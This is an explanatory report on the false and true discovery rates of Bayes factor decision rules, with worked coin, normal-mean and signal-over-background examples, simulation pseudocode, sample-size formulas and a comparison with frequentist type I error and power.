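# False and true discovery rates of Bayes factor decisions: simulation, utilities and comparison with type I error and power

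## Bayes factors, discovery claims and the rates that describe them

A Bayes factor compares two statistical hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed data. Researchers in the cognitive sciences and other fields use it to measure the evidence for an effect, and many claim a discovery if it exceeds some threshold, often 10. Two rates describe how such a rule performs. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the probability of claiming a discovery when there is no effect, and the true discovery rate (TDR) is the same probability when there is one. They are the Bayesian counterparts of the frequentist type I error rate and power. Researchers usually estimate both by simulating many data sets in which they know whether there is an effect.

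### From prior odds to posterior odds

The comparison is between a null model, H0, which usually holds that an effect is exactly zero, and an alternative model, H1, which holds that it has some other value. For example, H0 might hold that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and H1 that the probability has some other, unknown value. To get predictions from H1, the researcher has to specify a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible probability of heads is before the first toss. The simplest prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

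Now suppose that ten tosses give nine heads. The likelihood is the probability of this result at one particular parameter value. It is about 1% for a fair coin, 4% for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and 39% for one that does so 90% of the time. H1 covers all the biased coins at once, so it needs an average. The marginal likelihood takes the likelihood at every parameter value θ, weights it by the prior and adds up the results:

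p(data | H1) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ | H1) dθ

With the flat prior this comes to 1/11, or 9.1%. H0 has only one coin in it, and its marginal likelihood is 10/1024, or 0.98%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two:

BF10 = p(data | H1) / p(data | H0) = 0.0909 / 0.00977 ≈ 9.3

(For continuous measurements, probability densities take the place of probabilities.)

A Bayes factor of 9.3 does not mean that the coin is biased with odds of 9.3 to 1. Those odds also depend on how plausible a bias was at the start:

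posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the posterior odds are 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90% for H1. If the coin came from a bag in which one coin in ten is biased, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are about 1.03 to 1 and the probability of H1 is 51%.

The prior on the bias matters too. If the researcher had expected only slight biases, with heads probabilities spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the same nine heads would give a Bayes factor of about 1.4, because nine heads is unlikely with any of those coins. More data does not remove this sensitivity the way it often does when estimating a parameter. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021) warn in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* that the prior can strongly affect a Bayes factor even where it hardly affects the estimate.

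### Evidence and decisions

So far the coin example involves only inference, with the Bayes factor measuring how far the data should shift belief. Harold Jeffreys proposed a verbal scale for such shifts in 1939, on which 3 to 10 counts as moderate, 10 to 30 as strong and above 100 as extreme. Schad and colleagues reproduce the scale but advise against treating its boundaries as strict.

Unlike a Bayes factor, a discovery claim is all-or-nothing. The usual rule is to claim a discovery when BF10 exceeds a threshold k. The same evidence, nine heads out of ten, would support a claim at k = 3 but not at k = 10. Nothing in the theory of Bayes factors singles out 10. Schad and colleagues call it a heuristic convention and argue that a principled choice requires utilities, the values that someone attaches to right and wrong decisions.

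Another common heuristic is to pick whichever model has the higher posterior probability. *Calibrating Model-Based Inferences and Decisions* (Betancourt, 2018) shows that this is also a threshold rule, with k equal to the prior odds in favour of the null. With even prior odds k is 1, and with the bag of coins it is 9, so nine heads would be just enough for a claim.

A researcher can also report the Bayes factor without making a decision and let readers apply their own utilities. Schad and colleagues think this may often be the better course. In Betancourt's account, frequentist inference does not offer this option because it does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so its result is already a decision about which ones to keep.

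### The two rates

There are two possible truths and two possible decisions, which makes four outcomes.

| | Claim a discovery (BF10 > k) | Make no claim |
|---|---|---|
| H0 is true | False discovery: probability FDR | Correct silence: probability 1 − FDR |
| H1 is true | True discovery: probability TDR | Missed discovery: probability 1 − TDR |

Each row adds up to one, so two numbers are enough to fill the table:

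FDR = P(claim | H0)

TDR = P(claim | H1)

(Readers who look up the corresponding table in Betancourt will find the two entries for a true null the other way round. The formulas for estimating the rates, later in the same paper, agree with the order given here.)

For the coin, both rates are easy to calculate by hand. At k = 10, only ten heads or ten tails reach the threshold, each with a Bayes factor of 93. A fair coin produces one of these results with probability 2/1024, so the FDR is 0.2%. Under H1 with the flat prior, all eleven possible counts of heads are equally probable, so the TDR is 2/11, or 18%. Lowering k to 3 adds nine heads and nine tails, which doubles the TDR to 36% but raises the FDR elevenfold, to 2.1%.

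Realistic models rarely allow such a calculation, and simulation takes over. Betancourt's procedure has these steps:

1. Choose which model is true, H0 or H1.
2. Draw parameter values from that model's prior.
3. Generate a data set from those values.
4. Compute the marginal likelihoods and apply the decision rule.

After many repetitions, the estimated FDR is the fraction of all null data sets that led to a claim, and the estimated TDR is the same fraction for the data sets from H1. Both estimates have sampling error because the number of data sets is finite. With 500 null data sets and a true FDR of 5%, the standard error is about one percentage point.

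The frequentist quantities correspond to the same cells. The type I error rate is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a frequentist test keeps it below a stated bound for every parameter value the null allows. The null model of the coin allows just one value, so its FDR and type I error rate are the same number. They can differ when the null contains unknown quantities, because the FDR is then an average and the frequentist bound covers the worst case. Power is the probability of rejecting the null at one stated effect size, and one minus power is the type II error rate. *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (2025) traces the link between power and a specific alternative to Neyman and Pearson's work of 1933.

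The TDR averages over a prior on effect sizes. Power fixes one effect size.

With the coin and k = 3, power is 5% if the true probability of heads is 0.6, 38% if it is 0.8 and 74% if it is 0.9. The TDR of 36% averages power over every possible bias, weighted by the prior. A low TDR can therefore result from a weak experiment or from a prior that puts much of its weight on tiny effects, and the TDR alone does not show which. Frequentists have a different problem because, as Betancourt points out, there is no single power to report when the alternative covers many effect sizes. Reporting the lowest power is not much help, since it belongs to effects that are almost indistinguishable from zero. For the coin, it approaches 2.1%, the rate of discovery claims for a fair coin.

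The prior that generates the simulated effects can differ from the prior used in the Bayes factor. Statisticians who plan clinical trials call the first the design prior and the second the analysis prior. The design prior describes which effects are plausible at the planning stage, while the analysis prior represents the formal beliefs that the researcher will combine with the data, as *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) explains. The coin example used one flat prior for both. A sceptic could keep the flat prior for the analysis but choose a design prior under which most biases are slight. The Bayes factor for any given result would not change, but the TDR would fall.

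### Two meanings of "false discovery rate"

Most statisticians will associate the term "false discovery rate" with multiple testing, where a researcher tests many hypotheses at once and the term has a different meaning from the one used here. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, defined it as the expected proportion of rejected hypotheses that are wrongly rejected, with the proportion set to zero when there are no rejections. They took the word "discovery" from a 1989 paper by Soric, who had used it for a rejected null hypothesis. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, trace the idea back through a 1968 article by Seeger to unpublished papers that G. Eklund wrote between 1961 and 1963.

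Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the false discovery rate with a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments after heart attacks on 15 outcomes, including deaths in hospital. With the standard Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%, three differences were significant, but mortality was not among them. With their own procedure, which limits the expected share of rejections that are false to 5%, four were significant, including mortality. This limit applies to the list of rejected hypotheses as a whole, whereas P(claim | H0) is the probability of a claim when the null is true, whatever else is on the list.

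P(claim | H0) is the probability of claiming a discovery when the null is true, whereas the multiple-testing quantity describes how often the null is true when a discovery is claimed. Storey (2003) gave the second quantity a Bayesian interpretation in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*. Storey considered only cases with at least one rejection, and assumed identical, independent tests, a fixed rejection criterion and a fixed prior probability that each null is true. Under these assumptions, the expected proportion of rejections that are false equals P(H0 | claim), however many tests there are. Excluding cases without a rejection can change the rate considerably. If a procedure rejects at least one null only half the time, a rate of 10% by Benjamini and Hochberg's definition is 20% by Storey's.

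Bayes' rule then connects the two meanings:

proportion of claims that are false = P(H0)·FDR / [P(H0)·FDR + P(H1)·TDR]

Storey wrote this formula with the type I error rate and power in place of the FDR and TDR. The result also covers alternatives with many effect sizes if one treats the effect size as random. The TDR is then the average power over the distribution of effects.

Suppose that a field runs 1,000 studies and that 100 of them look for an effect that exists. With a TDR of 50%, those 100 studies produce 50 claims. With an FDR of 5%, the other 900 produce 45, so 45 of the 95 claims, or 47%, are false. Someone who took "an FDR of 5%" to mean that one claim in twenty is false would understate the proportion of false claims by a factor of more than nine. If half of the studies looked for real effects, the same two rates would make 9% of claims false.

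So the proportion of false claims depends on how common real effects are, information that neither the FDR nor the TDR includes. This proportion also describes claims as a group, not each individual claim. With one biased coin in ten in the bag and a threshold of k = 3, about 35% of all claims are false, but the chance of error is 49% after nine heads and only 9% after ten. Bates and colleagues call the probability that the null is true given the exact result the "local false discovery rate", a third quantity with nearly the same name.

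The Bayesian literature has not settled on one vocabulary. *A comparison of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with some Bayesian rules* (2008) uses "Bayesian false discovery rate" for P(H0 | claim). *Robust Bayesian FDR Control using Bayes Factors* (2013), on finding genetic variants that affect gene activity, also uses the term for the proportion of claims that are false, with claims based on Bayes factors. The 2025 paper on Fisher's randomization test calls quantities close to the FDR and TDR in the table above "Bayesian type I error" and "Bayesian power", which are harder to misread.

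In *BESS*, which describes a method for choosing the size of a clinical trial, Bi and Ji (2026) simulated 10,000 trials under a null hypothesis and 10,000 under an alternative. With 40 patients in each arm and their most lenient criterion, they report a type I error rate of 0.36, power of 0.73 and a "false discovery rate" of 0.33. The conversion formula gives this last figure at even prior odds: 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.73) = 0.33. As the table defines the term, the same rule's false discovery rate would be 0.36, which is its type I error rate.

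From here on, this report uses FDR to mean P(claim | H0), as do Betancourt and Schad and colleagues, whose simulations supply several of the cases below. It calls the multiple-testing quantity the proportion of claims that are false. When a paper does not define its terms, readers can tell which quantity it means from the denominator. The denominator is all the data sets from the null model for P(claim | H0), and all the claims for the proportion of claims that are false.

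## Testing whether a mean is zero, where the rates can be calculated exactly

Both rates were easy to calculate for the ten coin tosses because only eleven counts of heads were possible. The simplest test of a mean also has exact formulas for them, even though measurements on a continuous scale have infinitely many possible results. Suppose a researcher takes n measurements, each the sum of an unknown mean effect θ and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Under H0, θ is zero. Under H1, θ has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, written N(0, τ²), which makes small effects more plausible than large ones and positive and negative effects equally plausible. With τ = 0.5, about two thirds of the effects lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of half a standard deviation medium.

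### The Bayes factor and its cut-off

The Bayes factor depends on the data only through the sample mean, which it is convenient to multiply by √n and call z. If H0 is true, z has a standard normal distribution. If H1 is true, the noise still contributes a variance of 1, and the effect, magnified by √n, adds nτ². So z follows N(0, 1) under H0 and N(0, 1 + nτ²) under H1, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of these two densities at the observed z:

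BF10 = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) · exp[(z²/2) · nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

The first factor is less than 1 and shrinks as H1's predictions become more spread out. The second grows with z². In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) use the same formula to compare two versions of an online product, replacing n with half the number of users per version.

Setting BF10 equal to k and solving for z gives the cut-off c that |z| has to exceed for a claim:

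c = √{2 · [(1 + nτ²)/(nτ²)] · [ln k + ½ ln(1 + nτ²)]}

The two rates are the probabilities of landing beyond c in either direction. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, they are

FDR = 2(1 − Φ(c))

TDR = 2(1 − Φ(c/√(1 + nτ²)))

For n = 50 and τ = 0.5, the standard deviation of z is 1 under H0 and √(1 + nτ²) = √13.5 ≈ 3.67 under H1. The table gives the results for three thresholds and for a two-sided z test at the 5% level. The threshold of 11/3 is an example of a value that a researcher's utilities might produce.

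| Rule | Cut-off c | FDR | TDR | Power at θ = 0.5 | Claims that are false, at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF10 > 1 | 1.68 | 9.4% | 65% | 97% | 13% |
| BF10 > 11/3 | 2.37 | 1.8% | 52% | 88% | 3.3% |
| BF10 > 10 | 2.79 | 0.5% | 45% | 77% | 1.2% |
| z test at 5% | 1.96 | 5.0% | 59% | 94% | 7.8% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 divides the FDR by about 18 but reduces the TDR by less than a third. This is because the higher threshold excludes values of z between 1.68 and 2.79, which make up a large share of the noise results beyond 1.68 but only a small share of the results from real effects. Even at k = 1 the TDR is only 65%, because the prior includes many effects that can hardly be detected with 50 measurements. For example, at θ = 0.2 the power is 8% for the rule with k = 10 and 29% for the z test.

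### What the z test does differently

The z test finds more of the effects (59% against 45% on average, and 94% against 77% at θ = 0.5), but it also makes nearly ten times as many false claims. Both methods use the same information from the data, because each compares |z| with a cut-off. A z that is just significant at the 5% level has a Bayes factor of 1.6, so the z test is the same rule as BF10 > 1.6, at least for this n and this prior.

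As the sample grows, the z test gains power but its rate of false claims stays at 5%. A fixed Bayes factor threshold gains power and also lowers the rate of false claims. With 1,000 measurements instead of 50, the FDR at k = 10 falls to 0.14% and the TDR rises to 84%, compared with an average power of 90% for the z test. At this sample size, a result that is only just significant has a Bayes factor of 0.43, so the z test rejects the null even though the data favour the null by more than two to one.

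The Bayes factor can also favour the null, but not strongly here. BF10 is smallest when the sample mean is exactly zero, where the exponential equals 1 and BF10 is 1/√13.5, or 0.27. The strongest possible evidence for the null is therefore 3.7 to 1, which is moderate on Jeffreys's scale. Ten-to-one evidence for the null requires at least 396 measurements, and with 396 the sample mean must be exactly zero. A 95% chance of reaching ten to one when the null is true requires about 18,600 measurements. By contrast, 81 measurements are enough for a 95% chance of ten-to-one evidence against the null if θ is 0.5. Strong evidence for the null takes more measurements because H1 includes effects close to zero, whose predictions are nearly the same as those of the null.

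### Estimating the same rates by simulation

Comparing simulated rates with the exact ones here shows how well simulation works. In the pseudocode, tau_a is the standard deviation of the analysis prior and tau_d is the standard deviation of the design prior. Both are 0.5 for now.

```
n = 50;  k = 10;  tau_a = 0.5;  tau_d = 0.5;  N = 10000
false_claims = 0;  true_claims = 0

function BF(z):
    r = n * tau_a^2
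    return (1 + r)^(-1/2) * exp((z^2 / 2) * r / (1 + r))

repeat N times:                        # data sets without an effect
    x = n draws from Normal(mean 0, sd 1)
    z = sqrt(n) * mean(x)
    if BF(z) > k:  false_claims = false_claims + 1

repeat N times:                        # data sets with an effect
    theta = one draw from Normal(mean 0, sd tau_d)
    x = n draws from Normal(mean theta, sd 1)
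    z = sqrt(n) * mean(x)
    if BF(z) > k:  true_claims = true_claims + 1

FDR = false_claims / N
TDR = true_claims / N
```

For a more complicated model, only the data-generating lines and the function `BF` change. `BF` is then usually the slow part, because it has to approximate the marginal likelihoods numerically.

A proportion p estimated from N independent data sets has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With N = 1,000, this is 1.6 percentage points for the TDR of 45%, which is good enough for most purposes. For the FDR of 0.53%, it is 0.23 points, more than 40% of the rate itself. A run of 1,000 null data sets yields about five false claims, and three or eight would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the FDR takes about 19,000 null data sets. The two loops can differ in length, so it often makes sense to run the null loop for longer.

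Short runs may well produce no false claims. In this example, 100 null data sets have a 59% chance of producing none. The estimate is then 0% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is obviously too optimistic. A better report is an upper bound, the value of p at which a run without false claims would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives approximately

p ≈ 3/N

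So after 100 null data sets with no false claim, the researcher can report an FDR below 3%, and after 10,000, an FDR below 0.03%.

For simple tests, the error rates of Bayes factors can be calculated exactly, without simulation. Etz made this point in *A quick comment on recent BF (vs p-value) error control blog posts*, in response to two bloggers who had simulated the rates, and showed how to calculate the same answers exactly.

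### A limit on false claims

One result holds for every pair of models, however complicated. Take all the data sets for which the rule makes a claim. Each of them has a Bayes factor above k, so for each of them

p(data | H1) > k · p(data | H0)

Now add up both sides over all of these data sets (or integrate, if the data are continuous). The left side becomes the probability of a claim under H1, which is the TDR. The right side becomes k times the probability of a claim under H0, which is k times the FDR. Hence

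FDR ≤ TDR/k

The TDR cannot exceed 1, so the FDR cannot exceed 1/k. Schultzberg and Frånberg point out that this limit still holds if the experimenter computes the Bayes factor after every observation and stops at the first success.

At even prior odds, the formula for the proportion of claims that are false reduces to 1/(1 + TDR/FDR). The ratio TDR/FDR is at least k, so

proportion of claims that are false ≤ 1/(1 + k)

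With even prior odds and k = 10, at most one claim in eleven is false. For other prior odds, the bound uses k times the prior odds of H1 to H0 instead of k.

In the worked example both limits are loose. The FDR at k = 10 is 0.5% against a limit of 4.5%, and the proportion of false claims is 1.2% against a limit of 9.1%. The limits allow for every claim having a Bayes factor barely above 10, but in practice many are far larger. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) proved in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* that the average Bayes factor among the false claims is exactly TDR/FDR, which is 85 here. They call this quantity the pre-experimental rejection ratio and want researchers to report it when they present a design. Their ordinary standard is 16 to 1, the ratio for the conventional 80% power and 5% level. The z test in the table has a ratio of only 12.

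An average of this kind can mislead about a particular result. Bayarri and colleagues discuss an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand with over 16,000 participants. Its power was 45% at the 5% level, which gives a ratio of 9 to 1. The trial produced z = 2.06. With a prior based on the study team's planning, the Bayes factor for this result is 4.0, and no prior could raise it above 8.35. Had z been 3, the Bayes factor would have been about 35.

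The ratio of power to significance level is also useful when real effects are rare. In 2007 a consortium searching the genome for variants associated with disease assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and a power of 50%, and wanted 10 to 1 odds that a claim was true. That requires a ratio of a million, so the significance level must be 5 × 10⁻⁷. The consortium reported 21 associations, and Bayarri and colleagues write that virtually all of them have replicated.

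### Checking the Bayes factors themselves

The proof assumes exact Bayes factors, but numerical ones can be wrong. The same algebra provides a way to check them. With no threshold, every data set counts as a claim, so both rates are 1 and the average Bayes factor over null data sets must be exactly 1, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. In the worked example, however, 10,000 null data sets would usually give an average noticeably below 1 even if every Bayes factor were right. About 29% of the expected average comes from results so extreme that the null produces them less than once in 10,000 data sets, and the variance of BF10 under the null is infinite.

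Okada (2026), in *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors*, recommends using square roots instead. The average of √BF10 over data from H0 must equal the average of 1/√BF10 over data from H1, and the two quantities have the same finite variance whatever the models. In the example, both averages are 0.71, and 10,000 data sets from each model estimate them to within about 0.007.

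Another check comes from gravitational-wave astronomy. Barsode (2026), in *B-B plot*, shows that, for example, a Bayes factor near 5 should occur five times as often in data from H1 as in data from H0. A plot of these relative frequencies against the Bayes factors should therefore follow the diagonal, but it will not if the simulated effects come from a different prior than the one in the Bayes factor. A wrong calculation can still pass both checks. If someone mistakenly used only the first ten of the fifty measurements, the result would pass because it is a correct Bayes factor for those ten.

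Once the Bayes factors are trustworthy, Barsode's relation can also save computing time when estimating a small FDR. One can simulate only from H1, add up 1/BF10 over the claims and divide by the number of data sets. In the worked example, 1,000 data sets then give a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. Counting false claims would take about 20,000 null data sets to reach the same precision.

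### Effects from one prior, analysis with another

So far the simulated effects have come from the prior in the Bayes factor. If the design prior has a different standard deviation τd, the cut-off stays where the analysis prior puts it and only the TDR changes:

TDR = 2(1 − Φ(c/√(1 + nτd²)))

If the researcher sets τ = 2 for both priors, the TDR at k = 10 rises from 45% to 82%. The cut-off also rises, from 2.79 to 3.16, so every effect is harder to detect. Power at θ = 0.5, for example, falls from 77% to 65%. Varying the two priors separately shows that the TDR rises only because the simulation now consists mostly of big effects, about a third of them larger than two standard deviations.

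| Analysis prior | TDR, effects from τd = 0.5 | TDR, effects from τd = 2 | Power at θ = 0.5 | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 45% | 84% | 77% | 0.5% |
| τ = 2 | 39% | 82% | 65% | 0.2% |

The true discovery rate (TDR) is lower with the wider analysis prior, whichever design prior generates the effects. If the effects come from τd = 0.5, the researcher who reported a TDR of 82% will detect 39% of them.

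A mismatch can also push the share of false claims above its limit. The FDR still cannot exceed 1/k, because it doesn't depend on the design prior. But the proof of the limit on the share of false claims uses the TDR under the analysis prior, while the actual share depends on the effects that occur. Suppose that the analysis uses τ = 0.5 and k = 10, but real effects have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The TDR is then 0.9%, hardly more than the FDR, and at even prior odds 38% of the claims are false, compared with at most 9% if the priors matched.

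### Simonsohn's objection to wide priors

Many researchers use their software's default analysis prior instead of choosing one. Simonsohn (2015), in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, argued that this makes them dismiss effects that exist. The default was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Simonsohn simulated studies with progressively smaller effects, increasing the sample size to keep the power of a conventional test at 50%. The Bayesian test wrongly supported the null, by at least 3 to 1, in about 5% of studies when the effect was 0.64, and five times as often when it was 0.28. A Facebook experiment had found that showing users pictures of friends who had voted raised turnout by 0.39% (p = 0.02), but the default Bayes factor favoured the null by 35 to 1.

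The formula for BF10 explains both findings. In Simonsohn's simulations, z stays around 2 as n grows, so the exponential term stays roughly constant while the penalty √(1 + nτ²) keeps increasing. A p-value of 0.02 corresponds to z = 2.33, which gives a Bayes factor of 35 to 1 for the null once the penalty reaches about 520.

Morey (2015), in *All about that "bias, bias, bias" (it's no trouble)*, replied that the default is a family of priors with an adjustable width, and that anyone looking for a small effect should adjust it. Morey also argued that any sensible measure of evidence has to treat small observed effects as support for the null at first. With no data the evidence is neutral, and an observed effect of exactly zero must increasingly favour the null as the sample grows. An observed effect very close to zero must therefore give almost the same evidence at first, before the evidence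 turns against the null. In the worked example, with a sample mean of 0.2 and τ = 0.5, BF10 likewise drops to 0.57 at about 20 measurements, is back above 1 by 100 and reaches 7 at 200.

This explains why the pattern occurs but does not fully answer Simonsohn, whose effects shrank as the samples grew. How soon the evidence changes direction depends on τ, so the advice to adjust τ matters a good deal.

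A wide prior lowers the true discovery rate only modestly, from 45% to 39% when effects come from τd = 0.5. Its larger drawback is that it more often supports the null when there is an effect. With 50 measurements and an effect of 0.28, which the z test detects half the time, the Bayes factor favours the null by at least 3 to 1 in 42% of data sets with τ = 2 and in 9% with τ = 0.5. The wide prior also supports the null correctly more often, reaching the same level of support for a true null in 92% of data sets, against 49% with τ = 0.5. Simonsohn's objection therefore applies most strongly to researchers who use a wide default prior, expect small effects and then claim that there is no effect.

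Informed priors reduce the problem if the information is good. Dienes (2019), in *How Do I Know What My Theory Predicts?*, offers simple heuristics for working out the effect size a theory implies. Simonsohn (2019), in *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors*, doubts that theories in social science can supply such numbers. Simonsohn imagines a researcher who tests whether an arbitrary number influences guesses about the lengths of rivers, and who bases the prior on earlier studies of door heights, where the average effect was 0.8. The river study finds an effect of 0.24 with p < 0.0001, yet the Bayes factor favours the null. Simonsohn objects that this refutes only the idea that the effect is similar for rivers and doors, which nobody wanted to test.

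Bayarri and colleagues suggest that a frequentist can treat the prior as a set of weights that specify where the test should have high power, whether or not the researcher believes that effects of that size are likely. This avoids part of the dispute. On this view, someone who cares about effects of 0.2 should choose a narrow prior for that reason alone, although the resulting Bayes factor would still not be a fair test of a theory that predicts large effects. The view does give a reason for choosing one width over another, and the table above shows the trade-offs.

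Simonsohn exempts Bayes factors from the criticism if they compare zero with a single alternative value and that value is the smallest effect of interest.

### Choosing a sample size without simulation

Researchers planning a study usually need to know how large n must be for a given TDR or power. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, generalise the formulas above to any approximately normal estimate, including differences between groups, log odds ratios and correlations. Their analysis and design priors can each be either a single point or a normal distribution with any mean. Power then always has an exact formula. The sample size has one in some cases and can otherwise be found numerically. Their R package, bfpwr, does these calculations. A later CRAN package, *BayesPower* (2026), adds an interactive application and covers a range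 of common tests.

One case with a formula is the worked example, where both priors are N(0, τ²). In the notation used here, the approximate sample size is

n = (1/τ²) · (1/k²) · exp{−W₋₁(−q²/k²)}

where q is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability TDR/2, and W₋₁ is a branch of the Lambert W function, which solves w·e^w = x for w. For k = 10 and a TDR of 80%, everything after 1/τ² comes to 150, so with τ = 0.5 the study needs 600 measurements. A TDR of 90% takes about 2,800 and one of 95% about 12,900. The numbers grow so quickly because each further gain has to come from effects closer to zero. Pawel and Held consider the formula of limited practical use, since researchers who plan a study usually have reasons to expect an effect that is not zero.

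Pawel and Held's psychological example is more typical. Two groups differ by an unknown number of standard deviations, the analysis prior is normal around zero with a variance of 1/2, and a claim requires a BF10 of at least 6. If the true difference is exactly 0.5, 153 people per group give a power of 95%. If the planner is unsure and uses a design prior around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same power requires 211. With 153 and 211 people per group, the chance of six-to-one support for a true null is only around 20% and 50%, respectively. Raising it to 95% would take 6,691 people per group. An analysis prior that gives no weight to effects of exactly zero and little to those nearby cuts this to 997, but then detecting a difference of 0.5 takes 302 people per group instead of 153. They also simulated the original example with 1,000 data sets per sample size, and the results closely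 followed the exact curves, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

They apply the single-value alternative to a trial of the antidepressant mirtazapine for agitation in people with dementia. The investigators planned for a 6-point improvement on an agitation scale, which required 99 patients per group by the conventional formula. For an 80% chance of a Bayes factor of at least 10 in favour of a 6-point improvement over no improvement, the trial would have needed 124 per group. With a design prior that lets the true improvement vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 2, it would have needed 195 per group. With this prior, no sample size could raise the power above 93%, because given enough data the Bayes factor favours whichever of the two values is closer to the truth, and 7% of the effects in the design prior are closer to zero than to 6. The trial found an improvement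 of 1.74 points, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.7 in favour of no improvement.

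## A search for a signal over an uncertain background

In the test of a mean, the null model had no unknown quantities, so the false discovery rate (FDR) and the type I error rate were the same number. In most experiments, the null model does have unknowns. A physicist looking for a faint signal, for example, also records unrelated background events and knows only roughly how many to expect. Statisticians call this expected number a nuisance parameter, because the analysis has to account for it even though it isn't the quantity of interest. Bayesians average over the possible backgrounds, while frequentists guard against the worst one, so they can assess the same decision rule very differently.

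Betancourt illustrates the problem with a measurement y that varies around the sum of a signal and a background:

y ~ N(signal + background, σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that σ is 1 and that the signal, if there is one, has a strength of 3. The physicist has already subtracted the expected background, so what remains could be positive or negative, and gives it the prior N(0, 0.5²). The noise and the background together then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and y is centred on 0 under H0 and on 3 under H1. The ratio of the two densities is

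BF10 = exp[(3y − 4.5)/1.25]

The physicist claims a discovery when y exceeds 1.84, which corresponds to a Bayes factor threshold of about 2.3. This rule has an FDR of 5% and a true discovery rate (TDR) of 85%.

### The average and the worst case

Betancourt describes both kinds of calibration in terms of losses. Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters, here the signal and the background, and let a(y) be the decision that the rule makes after seeing y. Each decision has a loss L(a, θ) that depends on the truth. If θ were known, the expected loss would be an average over the possible data:

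L(θ) = ∫ L(a(y), θ) p(y | θ) dy

Frequentist calibration takes the largest of these values, and Bayesian calibration takes their average over the prior:

worst-case loss = max over θ of L(θ)

average loss = ∫ L(θ) p(θ) dθ

Frequentists do not take the average because they reserve probabilities for repeatable processes, and the true background is fixed. These formulas give error rates if we set the loss to 1 for a false claim and 0 otherwise, and consider only parameter values without a signal. The average loss is then the FDR, and the worst-case loss is the bound on the type I error rate.

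| True background | Claims without a signal | Claims with a signal of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% | 56% |
| 0 | 3.3% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 98% |
| 2 | 56% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Average over the prior | 5.0% | 85% |

If the background is really 1, the rule makes false claims four times as often as its FDR implies. If the background has no upper limit, the worst-case rate of false claims approaches 100%, because a large enough background puts y above any cut-off.

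Betancourt's simulation procedure reproduces the last row if it draws a new background from the prior for each data set. With 10,000 data sets from each model, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points for the FDR and 0.4 for the TDR. Holding the background fixed gives the other rows.

The same procedure works for rules with more than two outcomes. Betancourt considers a rule that can claim a signal, claim its absence, or make no claim, and warns that leaving out the third outcome can distort the expected loss. Suppose the physicist makes a claim only when the evidence favours either conclusion by at least ten to one. When there is no signal, the rule correctly reports its absence 69% of the time and wrongly claims a signal 1.4% of the time. When there is a signal, the rule correctly claims it 69% of the time and wrongly reports its absence 1.4% of the time. In both cases it otherwise makes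 no claim.

A frequentist simulation has to find the worst background, so it needs a separate run for each of many background values. This is easy with one nuisance parameter, but ten parameters with ten values each make ten billion combinations. Betancourt notes that frequentists often use large-sample approximations instead, which may replace each nuisance parameter with its best-fitting value and which need checking in every application. The Bayesian simulation draws all the parameters afresh for each data set, so extra parameters do not increase the number of data sets needed for a given precision, although they can make each Bayes factor much harder to compute.

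### Which guarantee is better?

The case for the worst-case guarantee is that a particular detector has a particular background. If that background is 1, then 20% of the detector's signal-free runs lead to false claims, however often the physicist repeats the experiment. The 5% rate applies to a collection of experiments whose backgrounds vary as the prior predicts, and such a collection may not exist. According to *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Bayesian inferences automatically have the right long-run properties when averaged over the assumed prior and data distributions.

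That property depends on the assumed prior for the background being correct. If the background's standard deviation is really 1 instead of 0.5, the FDR is 9.7%, and if its prior should have been centred on 0.5, the FDR is 12%. A worst-case bound does not depend on the prior, which is one reason drug regulators have traditionally asked for one.

The argument for using the average is that the worst case may be a background that nobody finds plausible. To keep false claims below 5% for every background up to 1, the physicist must raise the cut-off from 1.84 to 2.64, which lowers the TDR from 85% to 62%. Allowing for backgrounds up to 2 raises the cut-off to 3.64 and lowers the TDR to 28%, although such large backgrounds have a prior probability of only about 1 in 32,000. Betancourt calls the worst-case bound extremely powerful but very conservative, because unrealistic parameter values can determine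 it.

Without a limit on the background, no rule is useful, because a background of 3 with no signal produces the same distribution of y as a signal of 3 with no background. Any rule that usually finds the signal in the second case must also usually make a false claim in the first. The physicist therefore needs outside information about the background, either as a prior or as a limit.

A limit is also a judgement about what is plausible, and often a crude one. Setting a limit of 1 means treating a background of 0.99 as possible and one of 1.01 as impossible. Decision rules and priors are connected more generally. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every possible truth and better for at least one. The forum post *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?* explains that, under weak conditions, the admissible rules are exactly those that minimise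 the expected loss for some prior. For example, the frequentist cut-off of 2.64 gives an FDR of 5% to someone who is certain that the background is 1.

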